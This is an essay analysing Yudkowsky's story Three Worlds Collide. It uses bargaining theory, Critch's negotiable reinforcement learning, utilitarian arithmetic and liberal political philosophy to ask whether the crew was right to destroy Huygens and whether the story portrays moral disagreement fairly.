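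A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* thought Akon should have asked for untranslatable 2 before discussing anything else, so that humans could share feelings and understand what they were being asked to give up. The commenter added that Akon could also have asked the Superhappies to put both weaker species into stasis while small groups negotiated. Someone replied that the Superhappies see painful sympathy as a defect in themselves and wouldn't want to pass it on. The reply also argued that stasis makes sense between partners but is a terrible idea if you are fleeing from monsters.

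### Which values should count?

Harsanyi and Nash use the parties' values to choose an outcome, but the Lady 3rd's settlement changes those values, which makes it hard to say whether anybody has gained. In the table, full conversion is worth 0 to humans by their present values, but presumably 10 by the values they would have afterwards. If the later values count, full conversion scores 10 for both species and is better than any compromise. The same would be true of any other change that leaves its victims pleased with it.

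A commenter on *Humans are utility monsters* pointed out that if all that matters is how well people's values are satisfied, the most efficient policy may be to replace everyone with creatures who want things that are easier to make. To rule that out, a fair settlement has to be acceptable when judged by the values people held before the settlement changed them. Akon's living happily ever after in the last line of the Normal Ending therefore doesn't show that he got a good deal.

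Using earlier values creates its own problem, because a party can change its values before the talks begin. Suppose the amount of pain in human life can range from 0 to 20. Humans want 6, the Superhappies want 0, and a merger takes the average, 3. If the humans first alter themselves to want 12, the average becomes 6, which is what they originally wanted. Detecting lies wouldn't help, since the altered humans really would want 12. The Superhappies could do the same in the other direction if the scale allowed it, and the species most willing to change itself would gain the most. The Superhappies don't seem to have done this, because they abolished their own suffering before they met another species. The obvious remedy is to use the values each species held before contact, but someone would have to find out what those values were.

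Repeated mergers raise a further difficulty. If the Superhappies merge equally with humanity, each side's original values have half the weight in the result. If the combined civilisation then merges equally with a new species, the original values have a quarter of the weight each, and after one more merger they have an eighth. In general, after n equal mergers an original value keeps

(1/2)<sup>n</sup>

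of its weight. The order also matters. After three mergers among four species, the first two have an eighth each, the third has a quarter and the last has half, although the last has done nothing to deserve it except arrive late. Weighting the merged civilisation by the number of species in it would give all four a quarter. That is fairer, but the original values still get weaker with every new species.

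One reader suggested that humanity could exploit this by breaking up into isolated groups, because the Superhappies would insist on a fair compromise with each group, and every compromise would make the merged values more human. After equal mergers with three such groups in turn, the Superhappies' original values would have one-eighth of the weight and human values seven-eighths. A rule of equal mergers therefore also needs a definition of what counts as one party.

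Values that get an eighth of the weight in a merger may get much less than an eighth of the resources. Suppose that a merged civilisation divides its resources between human art, which has one-eighth of the weight, and Superhappy bliss, which has the rest. If the value of each is proportional to the resources spent on it, the weighted sum is greatest when bliss gets everything. If value grows with the square root of spending, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, art gets 2%. If value grows even more slowly, with the logarithm of spending, art gets a full eighth.

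Dilution could cause the kind of loss that Yudkowsky feared in "Value is Fragile" without anyone deciding to remove a value. But a new species may share some of a civilisation's values, and mergers don't weaken values that all parties share. If most species in the galaxy enjoy music, music would survive any number of mergers. Values that only humans hold would be most at risk.

### When the parties also disagree about facts

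So far, the weights have depended on power or on some idea of equality. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that they should also depend on whose beliefs turn out to be right. He considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. If they have the same beliefs, the machine can maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, in line with Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, a fixed sum can leave each party worse off, by its own beliefs, than another policy would.

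In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

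Both prefer this plan, though one of them will end up with nothing. A robot with fixed weights can't follow it, because the plan requires favouring a different person depending on what the robot sees. Critch proves that if a plan can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off, the machine following it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine observes. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes this as a bet between the parties, with their weights in the joint utility function as the stakes.

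Humans and Superhappies have a good deal to bet about. Suppose they begin with equal weights and ask a machine to carry out the settlement. The humans think it 80% likely that large numbers of people will kill themselves before the change reaches them, while the Superhappies think it only 10% likely. If the suicides happen, the humans' weight becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

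and the machine starts to favour human wishes by about eight to one. If they don't happen, the humans' weight falls to about 0.18. An arrangement like this might have reassured both sides, since each would expect the facts to bear it out. It would also have given some humans a horrible reason to make their own prediction come true.

The equation has the same form as the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The machine acts as though it were unsure which party was right about everything, including values, and learned the answer by watching the world. Critch suggests that if a person's mind worked roughly this way, shifting towards one set of values might feel like finding the answer to a moral question, which would help explain why moral realism seems so natural to many people. But this doesn't support realism, because the weights shift only to settle a bet, and predicting suicides correctly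 doesn't make human values true.

Critch lists several limits to his result. It doesn't determine what the initial weights should be, and a machine that served only the Superhappies would also pass his test of efficiency. It doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal, which a party might exaggerate to win a larger weight. It also assumes that each party knows what the other believes.

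In the Normal Ending, the humans hide their suicides from the Superhappies, who would try to prevent them. They carry out the bodies in plain, unmarked boxes in case the aliens are watching from their ship. The Superhappies had come to end suffering, but nobody told them how much their own terms would cause. The commenter who wanted Akon to ask for untranslatable 2 also thought he should have warned the Lady 3rd that many people would rather die than accept her offer. Another commenter called giving such a warning basic negotiating technique.

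## Was it right to destroy the star?

Akon accepts the Superhappies' terms because the only escape his crew have found, blowing up a star, would leave the Babyeaters free to go on eating their children. In the True Ending, the crew blow up a different star. This kills about fifteen billion people, but humanity stays as it is and the Superhappies can still rescue the children.

### A map with four places on it

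The Ship's Engineer finds the weapon by having the Babyeaters' physics compared with human physics. Nearly all the constants agree. The exception, a constant invented for the story, measures how strongly a starship's drive acts on atomic nuclei, and the Babyeater value is ten billion times the human one. The Engineer tests it on the ship's own drive and finds that the Babyeaters are right. Human physicists had evidently hidden the true value because anyone who knew it could work out how to make a star explode using any ship with a medium-sized drive. They published a false value and claimed that measuring the constant took a generator the size of a small moon.

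Destroying a star also destroys every starline connected to it, so the weapon can cut off travel between systems. Starlines connect Earth to Huygens, Huygens to the nova, and the nova separately to Babyeater space and Superhappy space. The weapon's effect therefore depends on which star the crew destroy.

| Star destroyed | Can the Superhappies still reach humans? | Can they still reach the Babyeater children? | Who dies |
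|---|---|---|---|
| **The nova's companion** | No | No | The ship's crew |
| **Huygens** | No | Yes | About fifteen billion people and the crew |
| **The Sun** | Only at Huygens and any colony joined directly to it | Yes | Everyone who can't leave Earth's system in time |

The Lord Pilot immediately proposes destroying the companion star, almost cheerfully, since only the people in the room would die. Then Akon reminds him of the children, and they give up the plan. Nobody at the table thinks of going back one jump and destroying Huygens.

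### The contest

Part five breaks off as the Confessor sweeps out his arm, stunner in hand. Yudkowsky gave his readers one possible target, the Lord Pilot, and asked them to find the alternative. He took the idea from visual novels, illustrated computer games in which the player's choices lead to different endings. These games often pair a True Ending with either a Good Ending or a Normal Ending, and he explained that the names depend on which ending is sadder. The chapter titles in *Three Worlds Collide* pair "True" with "Normal", which suggests he thought the ending without the fifteen billion deaths was the sadder one. He used "True" only to mean what really happened in the story's world.

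Several readers solved the puzzle. One suggested jumping one star back towards Earth and blowing that star up. Another noticed that this would leave the route from the Superhappies to the Babyeaters open, but wasn't sure about doing it without knowing how many people lived at Huygens. A commenter, Peter, reasoned that if the first option was to cooperate, the other must be to defect, and that "the correct way to defect is to destroy Huygens." Another reader guessed that the Confessor would stun Akon, on the theory that the Superhappies' fast, perfectly pitched appeals had hacked his mind.

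Yudkowsky missed the solution himself at first. He wrote the Normal Ending, then realised there was another possibility and wrote a second ending. A reader called Simon asked why he had thought of blowing up Earth before he thought of Huygens. Yudkowsky replied that Huygens hadn't crossed his mind, and that he saw it was better as soon as it did.

### Last Tears

*[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, from LessWrong's 2013 rereading, summarizes the sixth part as "Humanity accepts the Superhappies' bargain," though much of the part is about people who don't accept it.

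The Confessor stuns the Lord Pilot, who has screamed and lunged from his chair, and the ship goes home to report. Some weeks later Akon stands on a hotel balcony on Earth, under guard because many people want to hurt him. A quarter of his crew killed themselves when they learned the terms, and he expects the proportion on Earth to be higher. Many parents have killed their children too. Akon thinks that was wrong, because the children would not have been so afraid of a world without pain. He also can't understand why the adults chose to die, since death changes a person more than the Superhappies would. The government threatened to confiscate property, but that did little to deter people who meant to die anyway.

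The alien ships arrive and lower shining tendrils towards the streets. The crowd doesn't panic, and the strong comfort the weak. Akon pinches his arm hard to feel pain one last time, then lets a capsule carry him up.

A commenter in the 2013 thread objected that the story sets up a supernova weapon that the Normal Ending never uses. The commenter also argued that utilitarians as able as the Superhappies should know better than to impose happiness with no way out, because having no acceptable choice drives people to suicide. Someone replied that it drives *humans* to suicide, and that the Superhappies had already shown how badly they predict humans. That explains the Superhappies' mistake, but not why nobody in the Normal Ending mentions the weapon when humanity has weeks to use it. Yudkowsky wrote this ending before he thought of Huygens, so he may not have noticed the gap.

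### Sacrificial Fire

In the seventh part, the Confessor stuns Akon. The Master of Fandom, the officer who gathers suggestions from the crew, protests that Akon didn't seem insane. The Confessor agrees, but says Akon was honest and would have kept his word, "and that I could not allow." He drops his hood, gives orders, and says he has betrayed his calling three times over. He denies that he is steering humanity's future, and calls what he is doing stepping in front of a bullet. The Confessor flinches when the Master gives in and addresses him as "kiritsugu", the title of the Superhappies' emergency commanders.

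The ship returns to Huygens and raises the alarm by placing a bet. It posts a new contract on the prediction markets, backed by nearly everything the crew own. The contract pays out if the starline to Earth becomes impassable in three hours and forty-one minutes, every human left in the system dies within thirty minutes after that, and no human ever passes through the system again. The crew sign it with emergency codes that could cost them all their property if they were lying. The ship's own markets had been useless all day, but this one works well as an alarm because nobody would stake so much on a hoax. Every trader with a family abandons the market and tries to get their children to a starport.

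The President of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse demands an explanation and soon guesses that the crew plans to blow up the star. She says she can't evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children in the time available, but with eight hours she could call in ships from Earth and evacuate everyone. Her Confessor begins to explain that any increase in the chance of the aliens arriving puts the whole human species at risk. The President screams back, asking if she is being told to "shut up and multiply", Yudkowsky's slogan for trusting arithmetic over feeling when lives are at stake. She then demands at least nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship if the crew refuses, and her Confessor stuns her.

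The crew feed energy into the star until this causes runaway fusion. Before the starline closes, the Lord Pilot sends humanity a last message: "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

### Atonement

The epilogue covers the nine minutes before the blast reaches the ship. Ships full of children are stranded where the starline used to be because their pilots waited to load one more child. The crew joke about what holds its value in a market that will end in nine minutes. The Lady Sensory feels oddly peaceful, and the Lord Pilot feels numb. The Engineer, whose home planet this is, says it hurts. When the Lady Sensory suggests the Confessor could stun him, he refuses, saying that if hurting is that much of a crime, "then the Superhappies are right."

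The Confessor tells them that at seventeen he raped and murdered a girl, and enjoyed it. He had been thinking that what he is doing now might finally make up for it. When the Engineer points out that they have just killed fifteen billion people, the Confessor agrees and calls that "the amusing part."

The Confessor goes on to say that the officer who dropped the bomb on Hiroshima killed perhaps seventy thousand people, but would have broken down long before that if he had needed to cut their throats one at a time. He says a button makes killing easy, and so does the belief that one is doing right. When the Lord Pilot asks if he means that it wasn't right, the Confessor answers that, right or wrong, the belief is all it takes. Asked whether he can now die without regrets, he laughs and starts to say "Don't be ridiculous", but the blast interrupts him partway through the last word.

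The man who gave the order won't vouch for it, and he also had a private reason to want it. He tells the others that he had always resented being a victim for someone else to save, and that he feels better now. That doesn't make him wrong about Huygens, but his strong need to rescue somebody makes him a poor judge of whether the rescue was worth the harm it did.

The readers' comments support his remark about buttons. One reader called the True Ending a win for everyone, since the Superhappies would save the Babyeater children and be the only ones to lose anything. Someone replied that "possibly billions of Huygens humans" would lose too.

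### Fifteen billion deaths against a changed species

Yudkowsky never says how many humans there are. Suppose there are a trillion, and suppose that for the average person the Superhappies' changes would be a fraction *v* as bad as death. Counting only people now alive, destroying Huygens then prevents more harm than it causes if

*v* × 1,000 billion > 15 billion

or *v* > 1.5%. People in this future live for centuries. For someone with five hundred years ahead of them, 1.5% is seven and a half years, so the question is roughly whether they would give up seven and a half years to stay as they are. Plenty of people might. Those who would welcome the changes have a negative *v*, however, and many children probably belong in that group. If the average is negative, no number of people can justify the destruction. Adding future generations makes the answer more extreme in whichever direction it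 already pointed.

People die in the Normal Ending too. If humanity numbered a trillion and a quarter of them killed themselves, as a quarter of the crew did, 250 billion would die. At that rate, the True Ending kills fewer people whenever humanity numbers more than 60 billion. One commenter made the same point by guessing that there were fifteen trillion humans, in which case a suicide rate of one in a thousand would match the loss of Huygens. This seems to me the best argument for what the crew did, though they never make it. It has two weaknesses. Most of the adults who died in the Normal Ending chose to die, whereas nobody on Huygens did. The Superhappies would also have tried to prevent the suicides if anyone had told them.

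A reader called Tyrrell wouldn't have accepted the Superhappies' changes even as a gift, but he couldn't see how fifteen billion deaths would be better, however many humans would otherwise be changed. He thought that doing something bad to two people is less than twice as bad as doing it to one, and that the total harm may approach a limit as the number of people grows. On this view, the harm of altering people might never outweigh the deaths, however many were altered. But the harm of deaths should have a limit too, and fifteen billion deaths would presumably come close to it. The question is then whether killing a great many people is worse than altering a great many, and Tyrrell clearly thought it was.

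Others would refuse to weigh the numbers at all, because the fifteen billion have a right not to be killed for other people's benefit. The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed a narrow exception he called supreme emergency, in which a government may override the rights of the innocent because a danger is both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. His example was Britain facing Nazi Germany alone. The Superhappies are only weeks away, so the danger is imminent, but it is hard to put them in the same class as the Nazis, since they mean to take away heartbreak and offer to learn jokes in return.

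### What the people of Huygens knew

The President asks the Lord Pilot whether the aliens intend to wipe out the human species. He smiles thinly and answers that their values are incompatible with human ones and that they are skilled with biotechnology. He then says, "Let's leave it at that," which leaves her to imagine a plague. He never tells her that the aliens want to abolish pain and embarrassment, or that the ship's commander had accepted their offer.

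He also tells her that the crew arranged for the aliens to hear "a plausible lie". This isn't true either, because Akon meant what he said. Yudkowsky confirmed this in the comments and added that a speaker's sincerity defeats many potential methods of lie detection. Akon's statement became useful as a deception only when the Confessor stunned him.

Someone could defend the crew by arguing that people would have agreed to the decision in advance. With a trillion humans, a person who didn't know where they lived would have a 1.5% chance of living at Huygens. If most people would accept that risk to keep humanity as it is, the crew did what most people would have wanted. But half a dozen officers were guessing at this consent after a terrible day together, and they could have checked their guess by putting the truth in the contract. Presumably they didn't because telling the planet might have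 caused resistance, which means they expected some of the people they were killing to disagree.

### Nine hours

Nobody in the story does the multiplication that the President accuses her Confessor of urging on her. She wants nine hours, which is five hours and nineteen minutes more than the crew will give her. Suppose the extra time would save 10 billion people. If losing humanity to the Superhappies is as bad as a trillion deaths, the delay is worth it as long as it adds less than

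10 billion / 1,000 billion = 1%

to the chance that the aliens arrive in time to stop the explosion.

The Lady 3rd has said that transforming the Babyeaters will come first and may take several weeks, and her people don't lie. If the Superhappies were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next three weeks, an extra five hours and nineteen minutes would mean an added risk of about 1.05%, almost exactly the break-even figure. If they did finish with the Babyeaters first, the added risk would be much smaller.

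Yudkowsky thought the danger was far greater. When a reader objected that nobody could evacuate a planet in eight hours and proposed eight days, he defended the eight hours. He argued that if anyone could get from the planet to the starline in 3.6 hours, a ship from Earth's side could reach the planet and return in at most 7.2, and Earth's space is busy enough to supply the ships to cover the planet. With eight days, he added, the Superhappies would be practically certain to show up. If "practically certain" means 99%, and the risk is the same in every hour, the President's extra time adds a risk of about 11%.

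That settles the matter if being changed is as bad as dying, but few people think it is. With an added risk of 11%, refusing the President makes sense only if

0.11 × *v* × 1,000 billion > 10 billion

so *v* has to be more than about 9%. Someone who puts it at 5% should want the crew to destroy the star but give her the nine hours first.

The crew ignore another good argument of hers, that nobody has ever blown up a star this way. The attempt might produce a flare that roasts the planet but leaves the starline open, so billions would die for nothing. If the method had only an even chance of working, acting quickly would give half the expected protection, and the break-even risk in the first calculation would double to 2%.

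The narrator says nobody could have called her thinking sane. Threatening the ship was reckless, since by her Confessor's reasoning it risked the species. But she had just asked how close the aliens were and whether the weapon worked, and no one had told her. Her Confessor, who was supposed to guard only her sanity, seems to have used the stunner to settle an argument about acceptable risk.

### A promise and a defection

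The Confessor acts because Akon would keep his word, but Akon had promised little, and nothing on behalf of Huygens or Earth. He told the Lady 3rd that he couldn't speak for all humankind and that others might decide differently, then said, "For myself, I am inclined to accept your offer." But he let her believe that humanity would probably accept, and she let his ship leave.

He also spoke under threat. Most people think that a promise made at gunpoint isn't binding, but Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who promises a thief money to save his life owes the money unless the law releases him, because he got his life in return. Akon got his ship back in return, and the crew used it to destroy the star.

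Readers argued about whether destroying the star betrayed a partner who had cooperated, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter Psy-Kosh thought it did, and counted it heavily against the True Ending. Another, Nick, replied that this wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because there both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and people who would blow up Huygens evidently prefer a complete break to a merger.

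Nick's reply assumes that mutual defection would have meant a complete break. If the Superhappies had been as suspicious as the Confessor, they would have destroyed the *Impossible* along with the Babyeater ship, gone straight to Huygens, and changed humanity by force, giving nothing in return. Most humans would like that less than the merger. The crew could do better than the merger only because the Superhappies trusted them, which is also what makes defection tempting in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

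Another reader thought the Superhappies had defected first by firing on a ship that had attacked nobody, so humans owed them nothing. Yudkowsky answered that, in the Superhappies' view, the Babyeaters had defected by turning down a compromise between all their goals, which the Superhappies regard as the most cooperative thing anyone can offer. The Superhappies had no such complaint against the humans when they let the humans go.

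The Superhappies can't punish the crew for destroying the star, because they will never meet again, but another species might suffer for it. The Superhappies have now learned what can happen when they let a weaker species go home to report, so they may not let the next one go.

Several readers asked why the Superhappies, who think so fast, didn't foresee the star's destruction. Yudkowsky answered that their speed doesn't make up for being bad at modelling alien minds and knowing little about deception. As evidence he cited the Lady 3rd's parting remark that she hoped the humans did not mind waiting, which must have been sincere. He also assumed that the Superhappies had no forces close enough to secure Huygens in time, and weren't sure whether destroying the *Impossible* would prompt the people at Huygens to blow up their own star. He allowed that things might have gone differently in the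 Normal Ending, where a Superhappy ship follows the humans home almost at once.

### Would they be found anyway?

A reader called Aleksei would have taken the deal, partly because he expected the Superhappies to find another way to reach humanity fairly soon. Yudkowsky replied that the starline network has no connection with ordinary space, so once Huygens is gone it is "exceedingly unlikely" that any human will meet the Superhappies again.

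Another commenter objected that exponential growth quickly overcomes any reasonable improbability. The Superhappy ship at the nova can double every thirty-five hours. Its descendants couldn't keep up that rate, since a nova supplies unusual amounts of dust and energy, but if they did, there would be 10<sup>50</sup> of them in about eight months, and they would probably find something that each ship had only one chance in 10<sup>50</sup> of finding. Yudkowsky said it wasn't clear that the Superhappies were expanding as fast as they could, and that the human population could also grow much faster with automated nannies.

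Yudkowsky took a related problem, raised by Michael Vassar, more seriously. Vassar pointed out that civilisations that expand exponentially should already have run into one another everywhere, unless they start out extremely rare. Yudkowsky had thought of this and decided to leave it as his characters' version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. He suggested that advanced civilisations might find somewhere else to go, and avoid starlines because anyone they meet might blackmail them.

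If the Superhappies come back in a thousand years, the deaths at Huygens will have given humanity that much time, which could still be worth a great deal. But humans would then face a species that had pulled further ahead and had a reason to distrust them. They might also meet less friendly aliens in the meantime. One reader wanted to accept the deal so that humanity would have Superhappy technology before that happened.

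The explosion also reveals that one ship can destroy a star. The crew encrypt the details for a single scientist, but everyone now knows that the method exists and that it came from comparing human physics with an alien archive. Earlier in the story, Akon thinks that knowing a secret exists, and where it came from, is most of what it takes to learn it. One commenter asked how humanity would survive the next few months. Another thought the method was just a bigger atomic bomb and that these people must already have rules for such things, though in the story their main rule so far had been to hide the physics.

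### Why many readers preferred the Normal Ending

According to All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions to the story is surprise that anyone could think the True Ending is better. All The Tropes attributes this to a mistake in the plotting, since the Lord Pilot dies resisting a life of empty pleasure that the Superhappies don't actually live.

Commenters in 2009 gave more varied reasons. Psy-Kosh would accept the changes, provided they had no hidden effects on the rest of human nature. Another reader argued that people don't stay the same anyway, since a person at twenty-five differs greatly from who they were at five. A third doubted that a rational humanity would choose the True Ending, but thought ordinary people today would, out of the same fear of being altered that makes them resist longer lives. Russell Wallace defended the True Ending as more believable, because humans have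 seldom surrendered to conquerors without a fight, even a hopeless one.

A commenter called Steven argued that if the Superhappies are growing much faster than anyone else, the most important effect of any choice is its effect on them. Under the settlement they would learn humour and come to want more complex pleasures, and would carry those tastes wherever they spread. When Huygens explodes, humanity loses most of its influence over a civilisation that may soon be far larger than its own. Yudkowsky had considered such arguments but left them out of the story because the characters would then have to discuss everyone's rate of expansion.

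### The plans nobody on the ship considered

Simon preferred to blow up the nova system and leave the Babyeater children to die. He pointed out that he buys ice cream with money that could save starving children, and suspected that other people's values were much the same. The scale of the children's suffering is an argument against his choice. A reader worked out from the story's second part that each Babyeater adult eats about ten children a year and takes about a month to digest each one. On average, 10/12 of a child is being digested for every adult, so nearly half of the species is dying in pain at any moment. If there are a billion Babyeater adults, as many children die every eighteen months as there are people at Huygens.

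Some readers wanted to warn the Babyeaters, who had chosen not to attack when they could have. In one version, the Babyeaters would agree in return to eat fewer children, or send their own ship to destroy the star. In another, humans and Babyeaters would fight the Superhappies together. These plans reward the Babyeaters for keeping the peace, but they do little or nothing for the children, and the Babyeaters seem unlikely to bargain over a practice at the centre of their morality.

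A larger group wanted the crew to threaten the Superhappies. The crew would destroy the nova system, the only route to the Babyeaters, unless the Superhappies rescued the children and left humanity alone. This threat would be hard to believe, because the crew had just shown they couldn't bear to abandon the children. One reader suggested an automatic trigger, and another proposed that the Confessor stun himself so that nobody would be left to restrain the others. The weapon would also have to work faster than the Superhappies could react. Yudkowsky said that a star the size of Huygens simply takes three hours and forty-one minutes to explode. The Superhappies think at least fifteen times as fast as humans, so to them that would feel like more than two days.

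Michael, another commenter, thought that if Huygens was worth destroying, Earth probably was too. He reasoned that without Earth the colonies would lose touch with one another, and no single disaster could reach them all. Simon answered that each fragment would eventually meet aliens and have to keep breaking itself up.

The best alternative, proposed by a reader who signed as Anonymous Coward, would have spared Huygens. He suggested waiting about a week, until a Superhappy fleet had passed through the nova system into Babyeater space, and only then destroying the nova's companion star. The fleet would save the children, the Superhappies would lose their route to humanity, and hardly any humans would die. Others were appalled that he would trust such powerful aliens to go to Babyeater space. He said that he trusted nobody. He would watch them, and if he couldn't, he would destroy the star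 one jump closer to home instead.

The slow fuse is a problem here too, because any Superhappy ship still at the nova could interfere. But the plan doesn't have to be safe, because humanity would have another chance if it failed. One ship could wait at the nova while another went back to Huygens, started the evacuation and prepared to destroy that star if the attempt at the nova failed. Years later, a reader suggested evacuating the planet without destroying the star, using the weeks that the Lady 3rd had said she would need. Yudkowsky's remark about eight days suggests that the Superhappies would have arrived before the evacuation was finished. Even so, by his own figures, a few days would have been enough to empty the planet several times over, and the crew never ask whether they could have had that long.

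## Does the story describe moral disagreement fairly?

Most readers who proposed alternatives to destroying Huygens accepted the problem as Yudkowsky set it up, in which three species know one another's values, can't bear them, and have a few hours to decide what to do. Other readers thought that real moral disputes are seldom like this, and that the story seems tragic partly because of what Yudkowsky left out.

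### Do the species understand one another?

In a LessWrong post, *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved*, Vyacheslav Ladischenski, who coaches people in clear communication, objects that all three species may be surer than they should be that they understand the others. People are well calibrated when they are right about as often as they expect to be. Two sides may understand each other perfectly and want incompatible things, or they may only think they understand each other, so that some or all of their conflict is a mistake. People inside the conflict can't easily tell which. For example, the Lady 3rd wants the species to "compromise", but her people communicate by having sex, and nobody asks whether she means what a human would mean by the word.

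His remedy is for each species to restate the other's position in its own words before any negotiation, and for the other to rate the restatement's accuracy. If the Babyeaters replied that the crew had missed the main point, the crew would learn of their mistake before acting on it. The psychologist Carl Rogers recommended much the same rule for human arguments in 1951. Some evidence also suggests that such mistakes make conflicts worse. In 2022 Joseph Mernyk and colleagues reported that American Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated their opponents' support for political violence. When the researchers told participants the true figures, the participants' own support for violence fell and was still lower about a month later.

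The story's characters worry about misunderstanding more than Ladischenski allows. The Lord Programmer's software assigns only 70% confidence to its first translation, and he warns that even this could be a bug. Akon's first message tells the Babyeaters that the words may be wrong, and he asks the Programmer to send several translations. A day later, Akon opens the conference by asking for any reasonable interpretation on which the aliens don't eat their children. The Xenopsychologist can't offer one unless the whole archive is fiction. The Superhappies number the versions of their translators, and by the fifth part the Lady 3rd has moved from version 2 of the cultural translator to version 16. She says her people are still trying to work out why humans defend pain.

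She uses something like the proposed check herself. When Akon nods at her terms, she asks whether a nod means assent, and he tells her it is only acknowledgment. The question takes a few seconds and prevents a serious mistake. Earlier, Akon explains that he hasn't disabled the Babyeater ship because the Babyeaters didn't disable his. "You are symmetrists, then," she says, and nobody confirms or corrects it. One reader thought she wrongly took humans to want equal sacrifices. If so, a minute spent discussing the word "symmetrists" might have produced a better offer.

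The check would have helped less with the Babyeaters. The crew object to the children's suffering, and a better account of what the sacrifice means to the adults wouldn't reduce it. Their objection would fail only if they were wrong that the children are sentient and suffer, and they can't settle that by asking the adults to rate a summary.

Restating a view also catches only some errors. Suppose the crew are 70% sure that they have understood a Babyeater principle. If they have, the Babyeaters will approve their summary 95% of the time. If they haven't, the Babyeaters will still approve it 30% of the time, because vague wording hides the mistake. After the Babyeaters approve it, the crew should be

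(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.88

or 88% sure. A second round would raise this further only if it gave the mistake a new chance to show. If the software always turns a certain alien word into the same wrong human word, it will reverse the error on the way back. The Babyeaters will then see their own word and approve.

Ladischenski wants more than accuracy. He borrows a distinction from the psychologist Steven Pinker between shared knowledge and common knowledge. Two generals who have each discovered the enemy's position have shared knowledge. To attack together they need common knowledge, which means that each knows the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The species might need something similar to carry out a settlement, but one crew can blow up a star without anybody else's cooperation. For that decision the crew only have to be right about the Superhappies.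 (The post credits the decision to the Lord Pilot, but it is the Confessor who gives the order.)

A commenter on the post said it refused to engage with the story's premise, like asking whether the trolley has brakes in the trolley problem. That problem asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The objection is fair as a defence of the philosophy, since Yudkowsky can stipulate that the values really conflict. But the characters don't know what he has stipulated and have to decide how sure they are before they kill fifteen billion people. Readers can reasonably ask whether they decide well. The commenter also described the translator as essentially a superintelligent AI, but AI never worked in the story's future, and the human translator is an old program designed for slower computers.

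### Who speaks for a species?

The Lady 3rd treats Akon's choice as a strong sign of what other humans would choose. Laplace's rule, applied to one acceptance, gives a chance of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3, that the next person would also accept. But the Lord Pilot has just refused, and counting him lowers the chance to 1/2. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't mean that anyone had given Akon permission. Similarly, an estate agent can't sell the houses of unwilling owners just because she correctly predicts that most of the town would sell.

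One reader of the fifth part asked why species should decide rather than individuals, and why all communication went through a single channel. Another wanted members of every species to be able to choose any combination, including becoming "a painfeeling superhappy babyeater". A reader of the third part thought the aliens' request was like asking Columbus to speak for all of Eurasia. This reader expected some humans to convert gladly, perhaps even some of the ship's officers, but thought they couldn't consent for everyone else. The reader also wondered how the aliens could speak for their own species without consulting their home planets.

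The aliens may be less unanimous than they appear. The Babyeaters still execute heretics, so some of them evidently disagree. When a few early Superhappies gave up happiness to become better at helping others, the rest forced them back to normal. Both species seem united partly because the majority suppressed its dissenters. Nobody on the *Impossible* asks whether any living Babyeaters would like to stop eating their children, or suggests offering them refuge.

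The story also filters out some dissent among the humans. The Master of Fandom collects the crew's suggestions and removes any that are physically impossible, are wishful thinking or show "a clear misunderstanding of naturalistic metaethics". He offers Akon the full list, but Akon doesn't look at it. If a crew member had proposed reasoning with the Babyeaters, the Master would probably have removed the idea before the conference met.

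Yudkowsky has a partial defence. Akon tells the Lady 3rd that others may decide differently, and he expects representatives of the two species to meet later. Some choices also have to be collective. Humans can't close a starline to some visitors and leave it open to others, so destroying Huygens cuts off everyone who would have liked to join the Superhappies. Individual choice wouldn't satisfy the Superhappies either, because they suffer with each person who refuses.

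Consent requires someone who is able to choose. Aleksei, who would have taken the Superhappies' deal, suggested that they should be free to invite human infants to leave their parents, and expected every infant to accept. Others answered that children rarely want to leave their parents, and that a baby can't consent to such an offer.

### Could they leave one another alone?

One reader asked, with some annoyance, why humans couldn't leave the Babyeaters to their reprehensible customs and expect the same in return. In the story, Akon reports that his crew found leaving them alone unacceptable, and no one at the table defends the idea.

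People with different values share cities and countries all the time. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how people should treat beings whose values differ from theirs, whether human, alien or artificial. He replaces Clippy, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, with a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. Most of us would think this wasteful, but their own business. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do in their own sphere a "meddling" preference. Liberalism, as he describes it, gives people some control over their bodies, homes and countries, and asks others to respect those boundaries even when they could make better use of what is inside.

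These boundaries have exceptions. Parents may not torture their children, even in private, and a government's worst abuses may justify crossing its borders. Carlsmith thinks that when crossing a boundary is justified, the reason is often that it stops someone from violating another one. He points out that Yudkowsky chose aliens who eat suffering children rather than aliens who merely waste their resources. Carlsmith thinks a human who woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers should mostly leave them alone. He also gives the crew credit for trying to preserve Babyeater culture while saving the children.

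John Stuart Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). He strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy, but he opposed a "civilizade" to stamp it out. He thought outsiders should not interfere as long as the Mormons let dissatisfied members leave and the people who suffered under the custom didn't ask for outside help. The Babyeaters don't meet these conditions, since the children run away and the adults catch them. A liberal can therefore support rescuing the children without claiming a general right to correct other species.

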